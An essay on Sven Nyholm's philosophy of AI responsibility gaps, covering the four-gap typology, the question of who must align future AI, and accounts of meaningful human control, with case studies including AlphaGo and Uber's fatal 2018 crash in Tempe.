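# Sven Nyholm on responsibility gaps, value alignment and meaningful human control

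## Four kinds of responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when it seems that somebody should be responsible for an outcome, but it would not clearly be just to hold any particular person responsible. Philosophers mostly use the term for harm done by machines that act without direct human steering, such as self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Sven Nyholm, one of the main writers on the problem, is Professor of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence at LMU Munich, according to *Research Group Sven Nyholm*, a page of the Munich Center for Machine Learning. His chapter *Responsibility Gaps, Value Alignment, and Meaningful Human Control over Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2023 in *Risk and Responsibility in Context*, a collection edited by Adriana Placani and Stearns Broadhead.

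In the chapter, Nyholm sorts responsibility gaps into four kinds and argues that one of them may arise in the task of value alignment. He then asks whether two accounts of meaningful human control, including his own, can close the gaps. Value alignment means that an AI system's behaviour fits human values, goals or interests. Meaningful human control is control over an autonomous system that keeps humans morally responsible for what it does, even when nobody steers it directly.

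### Control, knowledge and the original gap

Being morally responsible for something means being a fitting target for praise or reward if it was good, and for blame or punishment if it was bad. Causing it is not enough. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter on the same debate, gives the example of a laboratory scientist who gets a fly in the eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison. She causes her colleagues' deaths, but she is not to blame for them as she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

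Philosophers usually place two conditions on responsibility. The agent must have had some control over what happened, and must have known, or been able to foresee, what might result. *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener 2024) calls these the control condition and the epistemic condition. Philosophers disagree about how much control is needed. *Responsibility beyond Control* (Van de Poel and Sand 2023) follows John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza in requiring only "guidance control", which means that the action must come from the agent's own capacity to respond to reasons, and the outcome must depend in the right way on the action. The agent need not have been able to do otherwise. By this standard, somebody who switches on a learning machine controls the act of switching it on, but it is unclear whether they could reasonably have expected the particular harm that followed.

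Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term by arguing from these conditions. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for faults in construction, and the operator, who knows from the manual what the machine will do, is responsible for its normal use. For example, the user of a candle is responsible if it burns the house down, but the maker is responsible if it explodes. Matthias then considers machines that change their own rules while they work. He imagines a Mars vehicle that stores video images of the terrain it has crossed, estimates how hard each stretch was, and uses these records to steer. The vehicle drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth did not command it to. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing.

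His other main example is a lift system that has learned the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting times, but could not have predicted this wait. Better engineering would not eliminate such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be justly held responsible for them. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

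Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a harsher conclusion from a harsher case. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and are plainly trying to surrender. There was no targeting error; the machine had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow goes through the candidates for blame:

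- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a system that learns and chooses for itself will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out, as an officer does who orders long-range artillery fire. But if the weapon really picks its own targets, the officer did not control the decision that killed these people.
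- The machine cannot be a fitting object of punishment, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to be held responsible for what they do. He also holds that a war is just only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that it would be wrong to deploy these weapons. But his argument depends on a strong sense of autonomy, and he grants that the weapons of 2007 were still close enough to artillery for the officer to be responsible.

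### Two distinctions, four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow both ask whom to blame for a harm that has already occurred. Nyholm observes that most later work addresses the same question, and that it is only one of the questions people ask about responsibility. He brings in two distinctions from general moral theory.

Backward-looking responsibility is responsibility for what has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is responsibility for seeing to it that something happens or does not happen. Van de Poel and Sand refine this distinction by basing it on the standpoint of the person judging rather than when the event occurs. For example, asking today who would be to blame if a dam burst next year is a backward-looking question, because it treats the burst as having already happened.

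The other distinction is between negative responsibility, for bad outcomes, and positive responsibility, for good ones. It can be as unclear who deserves praise or reward as who deserves blame or punishment. Combining the two distinctions gives the four kinds of gap in Nyholm's table.

| | Backward-looking | Forward-looking |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative** | Something bad has happened, and it is unclear whom one could justly hold responsible. Example: killings by autonomous weapons. | Something bad may happen, and it is unclear who has the responsibility to take precautions. Example: "obligation gaps" around self-driving cars. |
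| **Positive** | Something good has happened, and it is unclear who, if anybody, deserves the credit. Example: "achievement gaps" in automated workplaces. | Something good could come about, and it is unclear who has the responsibility to try to bring it about. Example: the alignment of future AI systems. |

These definitions don't refer to AI, and Nyholm illustrates the backward and forward questions with a ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian coast in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The backward question is whom to blame for the sinking, and the forward question is whose job it was beforehand to make sure the ship was safe. The crew had sailed with the doors open. The man who should have closed them was asleep, somebody else had failed to check, and the designers had also made mistakes. Investigators blamed a lax safety culture. The philosopher Philip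 Pettit holds that the company as a whole could bear the responsibility, while others see a "problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding a responsible party when many people each contribute a little.

Whether the ferry case is a true gap depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the case as only a problem of knowledge, because several people were responsible and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. On that usage, a gap exists only where nobody is responsible. Nyholm's looser definition requires only that nobody is *clearly* the right person to hold responsible, so he can count the ferry case as a possible gap. More cases count as gaps under his definition, but each is less alarming because some of them might close after a good inquiry.

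Nyholm first described the obligation gap in a 2020 book. On a common view, a person is obligated to do something if it would be appropriate to blame them for failing to do it without an excuse. It seems that a self-driving car travelling at high speed ought to avoid hitting anybody. But it isn't appropriate to blame a car, so on this view the car has no obligations. If no human would be to blame for a collision either, then it seems that no human was obligated to prevent it, so the gap exists even before a crash.

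*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers a good reply to this by pointing out that the developers of autonomous systems keep their professional duties, and that these become more demanding because nobody can predict every decision the system will make. Developers can have a duty to design and test with care even if nobody would be to blame for a particular crash. So there may still be an obligation gap over what the car does in the moment of danger, but a gap is much less likely over the precautions that people should take in advance.

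### AlphaGo and the missing credit

Nyholm's example of missing credit is a Go match. In March 2016, in South Korea, the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol played five games against AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind. Lee won the fourth game and lost the other four. Many people had thought Go much harder for computers than chess, perhaps out of their reach. A human placed AlphaGo's pieces, following the program's instructions without knowing the reasons for the moves. None of the people who had built AlphaGo could have beaten Lee, and none understood its strategies.

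In a note, Nyholm argues that DeepMind can take credit for creating AlphaGo, but that this does not settle who deserves credit for the victory over Lee. AlphaGo developed its strategies by studying thousands of games and then playing millions against itself. DeepMind created a program that could find such strategies, but recommending the moves that beat Lee was a different action, which DeepMind did not perform.

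Matthias draws the same distinction about blame. He allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but says that this is different from being responsible for the executive's wait. Anyone who agrees that the manufacturer isn't responsible for the wait has some reason to withhold credit from DeepMind. But the cases are not quite parallel, because DeepMind built AlphaGo to win at Go, whereas the manufacturer never wanted anybody stranded. Nyholm's note is therefore convincing about the individual moves, which nobody at DeepMind chose or could have chosen, but less so about the victory as a whole, which was the company's aim.

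The achievement gap is the same problem in ordinary work, and comes from an earlier article by Nyholm and the philosopher John Danaher. If doctors spend less time diagnosing patients and more time passing on an AI system's findings, correct diagnoses become less their achievement. If a machine-learning system spots a pattern that amounts to a scientific discovery, somebody seems to deserve praise, but perhaps no human contributed the ingenuity or effort that would earn it. Scripter (2025), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that the thesis is ambiguous. It could mean only that automation can create such gaps, or that automation brings a loss on balance. Nyholm's table depends only on the weaker claim.

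### Where the earlier lists fit

Nyholm's table also includes types of responsibility gap that other philosophers had already distinguished. Most of them belong in the backward-looking negative cell. One is Danaher's "retribution gap" of 2016, which arises when a robot causes a serious injury and people want somebody punished, but there is no moral agent whom it would be just to punish. The gaps that Nyholm draws from Daniel Tigard's work belong there too. Tigard separates three aspects of responsibility: attributability (who was the main agent behind the outcome), accountability (whom one should hold to account) and answerability (who can answer for what happened). His article is titled *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, but one can use the three aspects to say what a gap would consist in without agreeing that any exist.

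The fullest earlier list is that of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Their four are these:

- A culpability gap: nobody is open to legitimate blame, as with a road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- A moral accountability gap: people cannot explain their own actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
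- A public accountability gap: citizens cannot get an explanation of an official decision, for instance because a private contractor's software helped to make it.
- An active responsibility gap: the people who design or use AI are not aware of their obligations concerning it, or are not able or motivated to meet them.

Nyholm classifies the first three gaps as backward-looking and negative, and the fourth as forward-looking and negative. This classification is a little rough, because moral accountability is not only about bad outcomes. Patients may also want an explanation of a correct diagnosis.

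The active responsibility gap fits less well, for two reasons. First, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define active responsibility as a duty to promote certain shared goals and values, and they say that AI systems should ideally add to people's well-being as well as do no harm. Active responsibility is therefore partly a positive responsibility in Nyholm's sense. Second, the engineer in their example, who looks only at the technical benefits of a product, has an obligation and neglects it, whereas in Nyholm's forward-looking gaps it is unclear who has the obligation.

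Nyholm says that, as far as he can tell, nobody writing on technology and responsibility had discussed forward-looking positive gaps, the fourth cell, in those terms or connected them with value alignment. The debate had grown out of crashes and weapons, so writers looked for people to blame or people who should have prevented harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci came close to the fourth cell with their remark about well-being, but they did not ask whether anybody has a duty to secure the good outcome at all, which is the question Nyholm raises about alignment.

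Some philosophers think that few or none of these gaps exist. Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, and Kiener argues that when AI does harm, many agents are responsible rather than none. Nyholm's claim for the table is compatible with these views, since he says only that both distinctions are standard and that gaps of all four kinds are therefore possible, at least in theory.

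## Whose responsibility is it to align AI?

Nyholm gives the example of an AI system that reliably diagnoses cancer and suggests treatments that work. Its inner workings may be as hard to understand as AlphaGo's, but it does what patients and doctors want, so he counts it as successful value alignment. He asks who is responsible for bringing about such systems. Discussions of alignment are often about powerful systems that do not exist yet, so there may be no maker or owner to take on this responsibility. Nyholm worries that nobody has it, even though it seems that somebody should.

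### The argument

Nyholm states the argument in two steps. With its assumptions written out, it runs as follows:

1. Common-sense morality and many moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism and Kantian ethics, contain no strong responsibility to promote good outcomes.
2. The alignment of future AI systems is a good outcome that somebody would have to promote.
3. So alignment may be something that it would be great for somebody to work towards, but that nobody has a responsibility to work towards.
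4. It still seems that somebody should have this responsibility.
5. So there may be a forward-looking positive responsibility gap about alignment.

Nyholm takes his account of the common-sense view of responsibility from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who observe that people feel more responsible for the harm they cause than for the benefits they fail to cause. Most people blame someone who injures a stranger, but they see helping strangers as kind and optional. Persson and Savulescu explain this attitude by evolutionary psychology, but Nyholm takes no position on whether they are right.

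Consequentialism looks like an exception, because it holds that the right action is the one that brings about the most good. Nyholm notes that critics find such a theory too demanding, since it would make people responsible for constantly improving the world, and that many consequentialists agree people should have some freedom. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill thought the overall good is best served if people are free to pursue their own interests as long as they don't harm others, and later writers add that many human values involve favouring oneself and one's family and friends.

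Kant held that everybody has a "wide imperfect duty" to promote other people's happiness. People must make this one of their aims, but they need not pursue it all the time. The duty not to treat people with disrespect is a perfect duty and takes priority over it.

### Weak duties and missing duties

Kant's imperfect duty to promote other people's happiness is weak, but an engineer who gave their happiness no weight at all would still violate it. However, she could fulfil it by volunteering at a hospital instead of working on alignment, and so could everybody else. Kant's theory therefore gives everybody a reason to care about alignment but doesn't assign the task to anyone in particular. This is enough for a responsibility gap in Nyholm's loose sense, because there is no clear candidate for the responsibility.

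Consequentialism gives the argument less support. Bentham and Mill's claim was about what usually works best. If alignment matters enormously and only a few companies can achieve it, letting those companies pursue their own interests may not produce the best results, and a consequentialist would say they have to work on alignment. The demandingness objection is also weaker here, because one important task is a much smaller burden for a rich company than a duty to improve the world all the time. Even common sense has exceptions, since most people think a passer-by who can easily pull a drowning child out of a pond must do so.

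The premise that promoting good outcomes is optional is also in tension with the premise that somebody should be responsible for alignment. If promoting good outcomes is optional, then perhaps alignment is too, and there is no gap. People don't think a responsibility is missing just because nobody has a duty to found an orchestra. But if somebody should be responsible for alignment, then common sense and these moral theories have left out a duty. Nyholm leans towards this second view, since he writes in a note that they seem to fall short in explaining who would have the responsibility. The argument is therefore better evidence that familiar moral ideas fail to identify the responsible person than that no such person exists.

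### Roles and promises

People also have duties that come from their jobs and promises, and these don't depend on a general duty to do good. A doctor must try to cure her patients, though a stranger need not. Similarly, a company that sells a diagnostic system to a hospital has told the hospital that the system works, so it has a duty to make it work. Its engineers share that duty because of their jobs.

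But these duties start only when somebody accepts a job or makes a promise. A company that never goes into medicine breaks no promise to cancer patients. The company in the example also owes its duty mainly to the hospital, whose interests may differ from those of other people affected by the system. So roles and promises can often determine who must align a system that somebody has agreed to build, but not whether anybody must build a beneficial system.

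### Is alignment just the prevention of harm?

The premise that alignment is a good outcome to promote is also open to question. Misaligned systems can injure people, and everyone agrees that developers have a strict duty not to create harmful products. Nyholm's own example of a failure of alignment is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental self-driving car operated by Uber hit her in March 2018 after its software had switched back and forth between classifying her as an object and as a person. We can explain why people should have prevented her death without appealing to a duty to promote good outcomes.

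Nyholm considers this objection in his fourth note. He replies that, on this view, creating AI that does good would be only a means of avoiding harm. To him, it seems that doing good is an end in itself and that somebody should have a positive responsibility to adopt that end.

This is a good reply in the case of the cancer system. A company can fulfill its duty not to harm anyone with such a system by never building it, but the patients it could have helped would be no better off. Only a positive responsibility could require somebody to build it.

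The reply is much weaker when misalignment would be catastrophic. Suppose a company is about to build a system that would kill large numbers of people if its goals conflicted with theirs. The company has a strict duty either to align the system or not to build it, whether or not the company also regards doing good as an end in itself. It may be unclear which of several companies or officials should take a particular precaution, but that would be a gap in negative responsibility.

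Nyholm's argument still applies to people who could prevent a catastrophe they would not cause. For example, researchers might be able to discover how to make other companies' systems safe. If they work on something else and a disaster follows, they have failed to prevent harm but have not caused it. People usually judge such failures less harshly, so it may be unclear whether the researchers had a responsibility to help.

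### Ways of dividing the task

Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands*, start from the assumption that AI should develop in a beneficial, safe and democratic direction, and ask how to divide the responsibility for guiding it. (This is Erik Persson, not the Ingmar Persson on whom Nyholm relies.) They apply five principles from the ethics of climate change:

- Effectiveness: responsibility goes to those who can achieve the most with it, such as big companies and the governments of powerful countries.
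- Equality: people share the responsibility as evenly as possible, or in whatever way spreads the risks and benefits of AI most evenly.
- Desert: responsibility goes to those who create the risks and the potential benefits, which mostly means people who work with AI.
- Need: the people most vulnerable to the effects of AI get a larger role, or others guide AI for their benefit.
- Ability: responsibility goes to those with the relevant knowledge, money and power.

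Ability also limits the other principles, because nobody can have a responsibility to do what they cannot do. Persson and Hedlund also consider the reverse idea, that being able to do something means one ought to do it. This is plainly false as a general rule, but they think it makes some sense where everyone agrees that a task should be done and the only question is who should do it. Anyone who could help to guide AI would then have to help, as long as the burden on them was reasonable.

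If this is right, it closes much of Nyholm's gap. But it depends on agreement that somebody *must* do the task, and according to Nyholm, ordinary morality may support only the weaker claim that it would be good if somebody did. The desert principle avoids this difficulty because it holds people responsible for the risks they create. It applies to the developers of dangerous systems, but not to researchers who could have helped and did not.

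In a later study, *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*, Hedlund and Persson (2025) interviewed people with some influence over AI at research institutions, companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. The answers differed, but influence emerged as an important basis for responsibility. This is evidence that people in the field accept, at least in general terms, that power brings responsibility, though it does not establish that any of them would accept a particular task.

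Another proposal is to make humans responsible for what AI systems do. In their 2026 edited collection, *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli summarise a chapter in which Fabio Tollon and Shannon Vallor use the idea of vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility for what somebody else does. Tollon and Vallor think that humans can be responsible for problems that AI causes in the same way that a commander can be responsible for the conduct of soldiers. This idea is more helpful once a system is in use and somebody is in charge of it. It could explain who must answer for the cancer system's mistakes, but it does not by itself explain who should have created the system.

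### Who is likely to volunteer?

Even if nobody has a duty to align AI, somebody might choose to take responsibility for it. Nyholm expects people's willingness to do this to depend on what they would be taking responsibility for, and he describes two asymmetries.

People are keen to claim responsibility for good outcomes because it brings praise and rewards, but they usually try to blame somebody else for bad ones, because accepting responsibility can bring criticism, guilt, fines or punishment. So it will be easier to find people who claim credit for the successes of AI systems than people who accept blame for the failures.

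Nyholm also contrasts past successes with future tasks. It is easy to take credit for a success that has already occurred. Committing to bring one about can be difficult and expensive, and it takes time away from other things. There are exceptions, such as parents, who willingly take responsibility for their children's future. But Nyholm thinks people are much less willing to do this for strangers or future generations, and that the average corporation is no more willing. He paraphrases the philosopher Thomas Metzinger as saying that big technology companies typically care about their own interests and not about the overall good.

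Nyholm calls these asymmetries "hypothesized" and supports them by reasoning about incentives, without surveys or experiments. The asymmetries are plausible, but Persson and Hedlund give a reason to doubt that future tasks are always unattractive. They argue that responsibility must come with influence. For example, it would be irrational for an organisation to make its board responsible for the finances but not let it decide how to spend money. Similarly, anyone who takes responsibility for aligning AI can demand a say in what AI systems do. Some companies and governments may want that influence very much, so more of them could volunteer than Nyholm expects, though not always for good reasons.

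### When volunteering is not enough

Nyholm distinguishes the practical problem of finding someone willing to take responsibility from the normative problem of finding someone it is right to hold responsible. A hospital manager might happily take credit for the cancer system's diagnoses, but she would not deserve the praise without enough knowledge and control.

In later work Nyholm has paid more attention to what people deserve. In a talk in the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series* (2023), he argued that praise for what AI produces is usually harder to deserve than blame, using examples such as text written by language models and accidents caused by self-driving cars. *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), on his co-author John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains why. People can deserve blame for a bad outcome they did not intend if they were reckless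 or negligent, but to deserve credit for a good outcome, they must have made some effort or shown some talent.

Nyholm (2024), in *AI, Positive and Negative Responsibility Gaps*, combines this asymmetry in what people deserve with the asymmetry in what they want, and concludes that there is a third, in how easy positive and negative gaps are to fill. Nyholm (2025), in *The Future of Human Responsibility*, likewise argues that philosophers must consider both people's incentives and the standards for praise and blame. It is easy to find people who want credit for what AI does but hard to find people who deserve it, whereas careless developers may deserve blame and refuse to accept it. The 2025 chapter covers both praise and blame for what AI produces, so it extends the asymmetry between blame and credit more than the one between past successes and future tasks.

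Maximilian Kiener thinks that willingness can sometimes make a person responsible. He compares taking responsibility to giving consent or making a promise, where people change their moral situation just by communicating that they are doing so. He does not think this works for blame. If a military commander is not at fault for what an autonomous weapon did, announcing that she accepts the blame cannot make it fitting to blame her, and if she is at fault, the announcement is unnecessary.

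Kiener thinks people can take on answerability, which he defines as an obligation to explain what happened to those who may demand an explanation. It can lead to further obligations, such as apologising or preventing similar harm. Victims have an interest in somebody *owing* them an explanation, and a person can satisfy that interest by taking responsibility. Only people involved in developing or using the system can do this, because a stranger's offer might seem irrelevant or even insulting. Kiener accepts that nobody might take responsibility voluntarily, and suggests making answerability a condition of holding certain positions.

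Kiener's argument is about harm, but his comparison with promises suggests that volunteering to take responsibility works better for future tasks than for past events. Claiming credit for a diagnosis doesn't make anyone deserve it, but a company that promises to align its systems becomes responsible for doing so, if it can. For alignment, the practical problem of finding volunteers may therefore be harder than the normative problem of whether they become responsible.

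### Laws and companies

Recent American AI laws mostly aim to prevent harm. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give AI developers duties of precaution and reporting. These are negative responsibilities in Nyholm's sense, since a developer could fulfil them without benefiting anybody. The laws clarify who must guard against dangerous AI, but they do not make anybody responsible for creating the cancer system. This fits Nyholm's claim that people take duties to avoid harm more seriously than duties to do good.

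His predictions about companies also have some support. NUS's *Responsibility for AI* (2026), a report on a roundtable at the National University of Singapore, notes that developers may try to limit their liability, and that the companies deploying AI want to minimise their responsibility for things beyond their control. This matches what Nyholm says about avoiding blame, although the report describes interests and does not measure behaviour. In the collection that Nyholm and colleagues edited, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes companies cutting or sidelining their safety teams in order to release products. He argues that those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and vice versa.

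The AI company Anthropic says it has volunteered to take on the task of aligning AI. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Anthropic describes AI as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history and its decision to develop it as "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that focus on safety should be among the leaders. Anthropic is accepting a future task before anyone has succeeded at it, which Nyholm expects to be rare.

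This is not a clear counterexample, because Nyholm's prediction is about the average corporation, and *Lawfare* describes Anthropic as unusual. The bet also requires Anthropic to build leading AI systems, which a company interested only in profit would also want to do. A company giving up a large commercial advantage for the sake of alignment would be better evidence. But Anthropic's statement does matter morally, because a company that justifies building a dangerous technology by its focus on safety gives others a reason to hold it to that focus, even if it had no duty to enter the field.

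## Two accounts of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 used it for the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that scholars and policymakers widely accepted the principle, although nobody had a detailed theory of such control. The Science Diplomat (2026), in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, reports that governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules on these weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

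Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it is not enough to keep a human "in the loop", which means giving a person some part in each decision. Somebody whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has no information to judge by and no real alternative. Other people have a real influence on what happens but do not understand what the machine can do. Convicting them of a crime would be unfair, and also difficult, because criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) adds that a supervisor may be ineffective simply because the system works much faster and on a much larger scale than any human can.

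### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their theory on guidance control, the standard that Van de Poel and Sand also take from Fischer and Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza place two conditions on the mechanism behind an action, meaning the process by which the person comes to decide and act.

The mechanism must respond to reasons. When there is a strong reason to do something, or not to do it, the person must be able to recognise the reason and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. For example, a woman with agoraphobia may recognise that she ought to go out and help somebody in the street, but fail to act on that reason because her phobia makes it extremely difficult to leave the house.

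The mechanism must also be the person's own. This requires people to believe, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of it. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random, so she has to answer for it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that somebody else implanted.

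Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the account to systems of people and machines, drawing on philosophers who think human decision-making can include tools as well as brains. On this view, an autonomous weapon is part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, and one can ask whether the whole system responds to reasons and belongs to anybody in the right way. But unlike in a single person, the reasons, the understanding and the power to act in such a system can belong to different people.

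### Tracking and tracing

The tracking condition applies reason-responsiveness to systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if their belief tracks the truth, in the sense that they would not have believed it if it had been false.

A system can give correct answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

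To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant facts of its environment and to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, so that its behaviour would have been different if those facts or reasons had been different. Suppose a weapon destroys an enemy position, as its commander wanted. The weapon meets the condition only if it would have held its fire had there been children at the target and the commander therefore had a reason not to attack.

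The relevant humans may be operators, designers, lawmakers or others, and people can disagree about whose reasons count. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her bad reasons, and she is clearly to blame. This is sensible because the theory is meant to explain when humans are responsible for what a system does, and people are responsible for many bad things.

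The tracing condition replaces the requirement that the mechanism be the person's own. Philosophers already use the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. He may be incapable of controlling the car when it happens, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to cases with several people and a machine. At least one human involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things:

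- what the system can do and what effects its use may have
- that others may legitimately hold them morally responsible for those effects

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for how it is used. The commanders accept this responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think there is a responsibility gap in this case, because no one person understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for its use. They therefore recommend better training as well as better machines. They also want tracing to ensure that somebody is always able and motivated to prevent the harm, and not only to identify a culprit afterwards.

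### Proximal and distal reasons

A person usually has several reasons for wanting a machine to do something, and these reasons can conflict. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. An intention to brake or steer right is a proximal reason. A plan to get home safely is more distal, and so are the traffic laws and social norms that limit what drivers may plan to do.

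Their main example is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a lorry that its sensors failed to recognise. The car was responsive to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car was not responding to that aim. He had not touched the controls for a long time, despite several warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that the designers could have made the car slow down gradually and stop in the emergency lane when a driver failed to respond.

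They therefore conclude that more automation can mean more human control. A car that takes over from an inattentive driver may serve the driver's own plans better than one that waits for a command. But the person who gains control may be someone other than the driver. In another of their examples, John tries to drive past an accident, and his car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to help. The car is responding to a legal duty to rescue people, so lawmakers have more control over it than John does. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) accepts that an engineer who wrote the software, or a policymaker who regulated it, may be partly in control of a car and partly responsible for what it does.

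### Nyholm's six questions

Nyholm developed his own account in a 2018 article and a 2020 book, mainly to deal with harm caused by self-driving cars and military robots. He suggests thinking of such a machine as a member of a team in which humans are the supervisors. Like Tollon and Vallor, he compares the supervisor to a military commander. If a robot joins her unit and acts with some independence, she may be responsible for some of what it does, as she is for some of what her soldiers do.

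To find out who has this supervisory role, Nyholm asks six questions about a machine in autonomous mode:

- Who supervises it?
- Who can start it, take it over or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences does its way of operating conform to?
- Who is in the better position to observe and monitor what it does?
- Who understands, at least at a general level, how it works?
- Who can update it or request an update?

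The more the answers point to one person or team, the more sense it makes to hold that person or team responsible. The answers do not all have to agree, and Nyholm gives no weights or threshold.

Nyholm thinks his question about preferences closely resembles the tracking condition, and his question about understanding closely resembles the tracing condition. The second match is looser, because someone could understand how a machine works without realising that others will hold her responsible for it. She would then have the understanding Nyholm asks about but would not meet the tracing condition.

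The other four questions are a useful addition because they are about the practical power to intervene. Supervising, monitoring and stopping a machine affect what it does now, and updating it affects what it does later. An engineer who has left the company may understand a car perfectly and know that people could blame her for its faults, but if she can no longer stop it or change its software, she has little control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want somebody to be able to prevent harm, but their definition of tracing mentions only what that person understands.

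The accounts also have different purposes. Tracking and tracing are necessary conditions for a system to be under human control at all, and different people can satisfy them. Nyholm's questions are meant to identify who is most responsible, which makes them more useful after an accident. But they give a less definite result when the answers conflict.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The answers did conflict after an experimental Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Nyholm writes that the software classified her as a road sign, then as a bicycle and then as a person, and that she died on the way to hospital. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and that she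 died at the scene.

She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because the company was worried about false alarms, and not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

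The *safety driver*, Rafaela Vasquez, is the best answer to three of the six questions. She was supervising the car, was in the best position to monitor it, and could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering. Nyholm mentions some dispute about whether she was paying attention, but the NTSB found that her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

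The engineers understood the software much better than she did and could change it. They had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, but they corrected this after the crash. In Uber's simulation of the same events, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

Uber itself decided how the cars would operate. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Its self-driving system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking turned on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division.

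The question about preferences is harder to answer. As Nyholm observes, Herzberg's death promoted nobody's values or goals. But the car did conform to Uber's preference for avoiding unnecessary hard braking. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, it responded to a fairly proximal reason and failed to respond to the more distal reason not to kill anybody.

Tracking therefore failed, because the car did not respond to the fact that a person was crossing the road. Whether tracing also failed is less clear. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits and jaywalking pedestrians, and the NTSB found that her knowledge of the system was not a factor. She was at least in a position to understand the danger and her own responsibility. But the investigators also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, people's tendency to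 stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. So perhaps nobody properly understood how the car and its driver would perform together.

If both conditions are necessary, the car was not under meaningful human control, but it doesn't follow that nobody was responsible. Vasquez and Uber had the job of keeping the car under control, and they can be responsible for failing to do so, much as the drunk driver is responsible for making himself unfit to drive.

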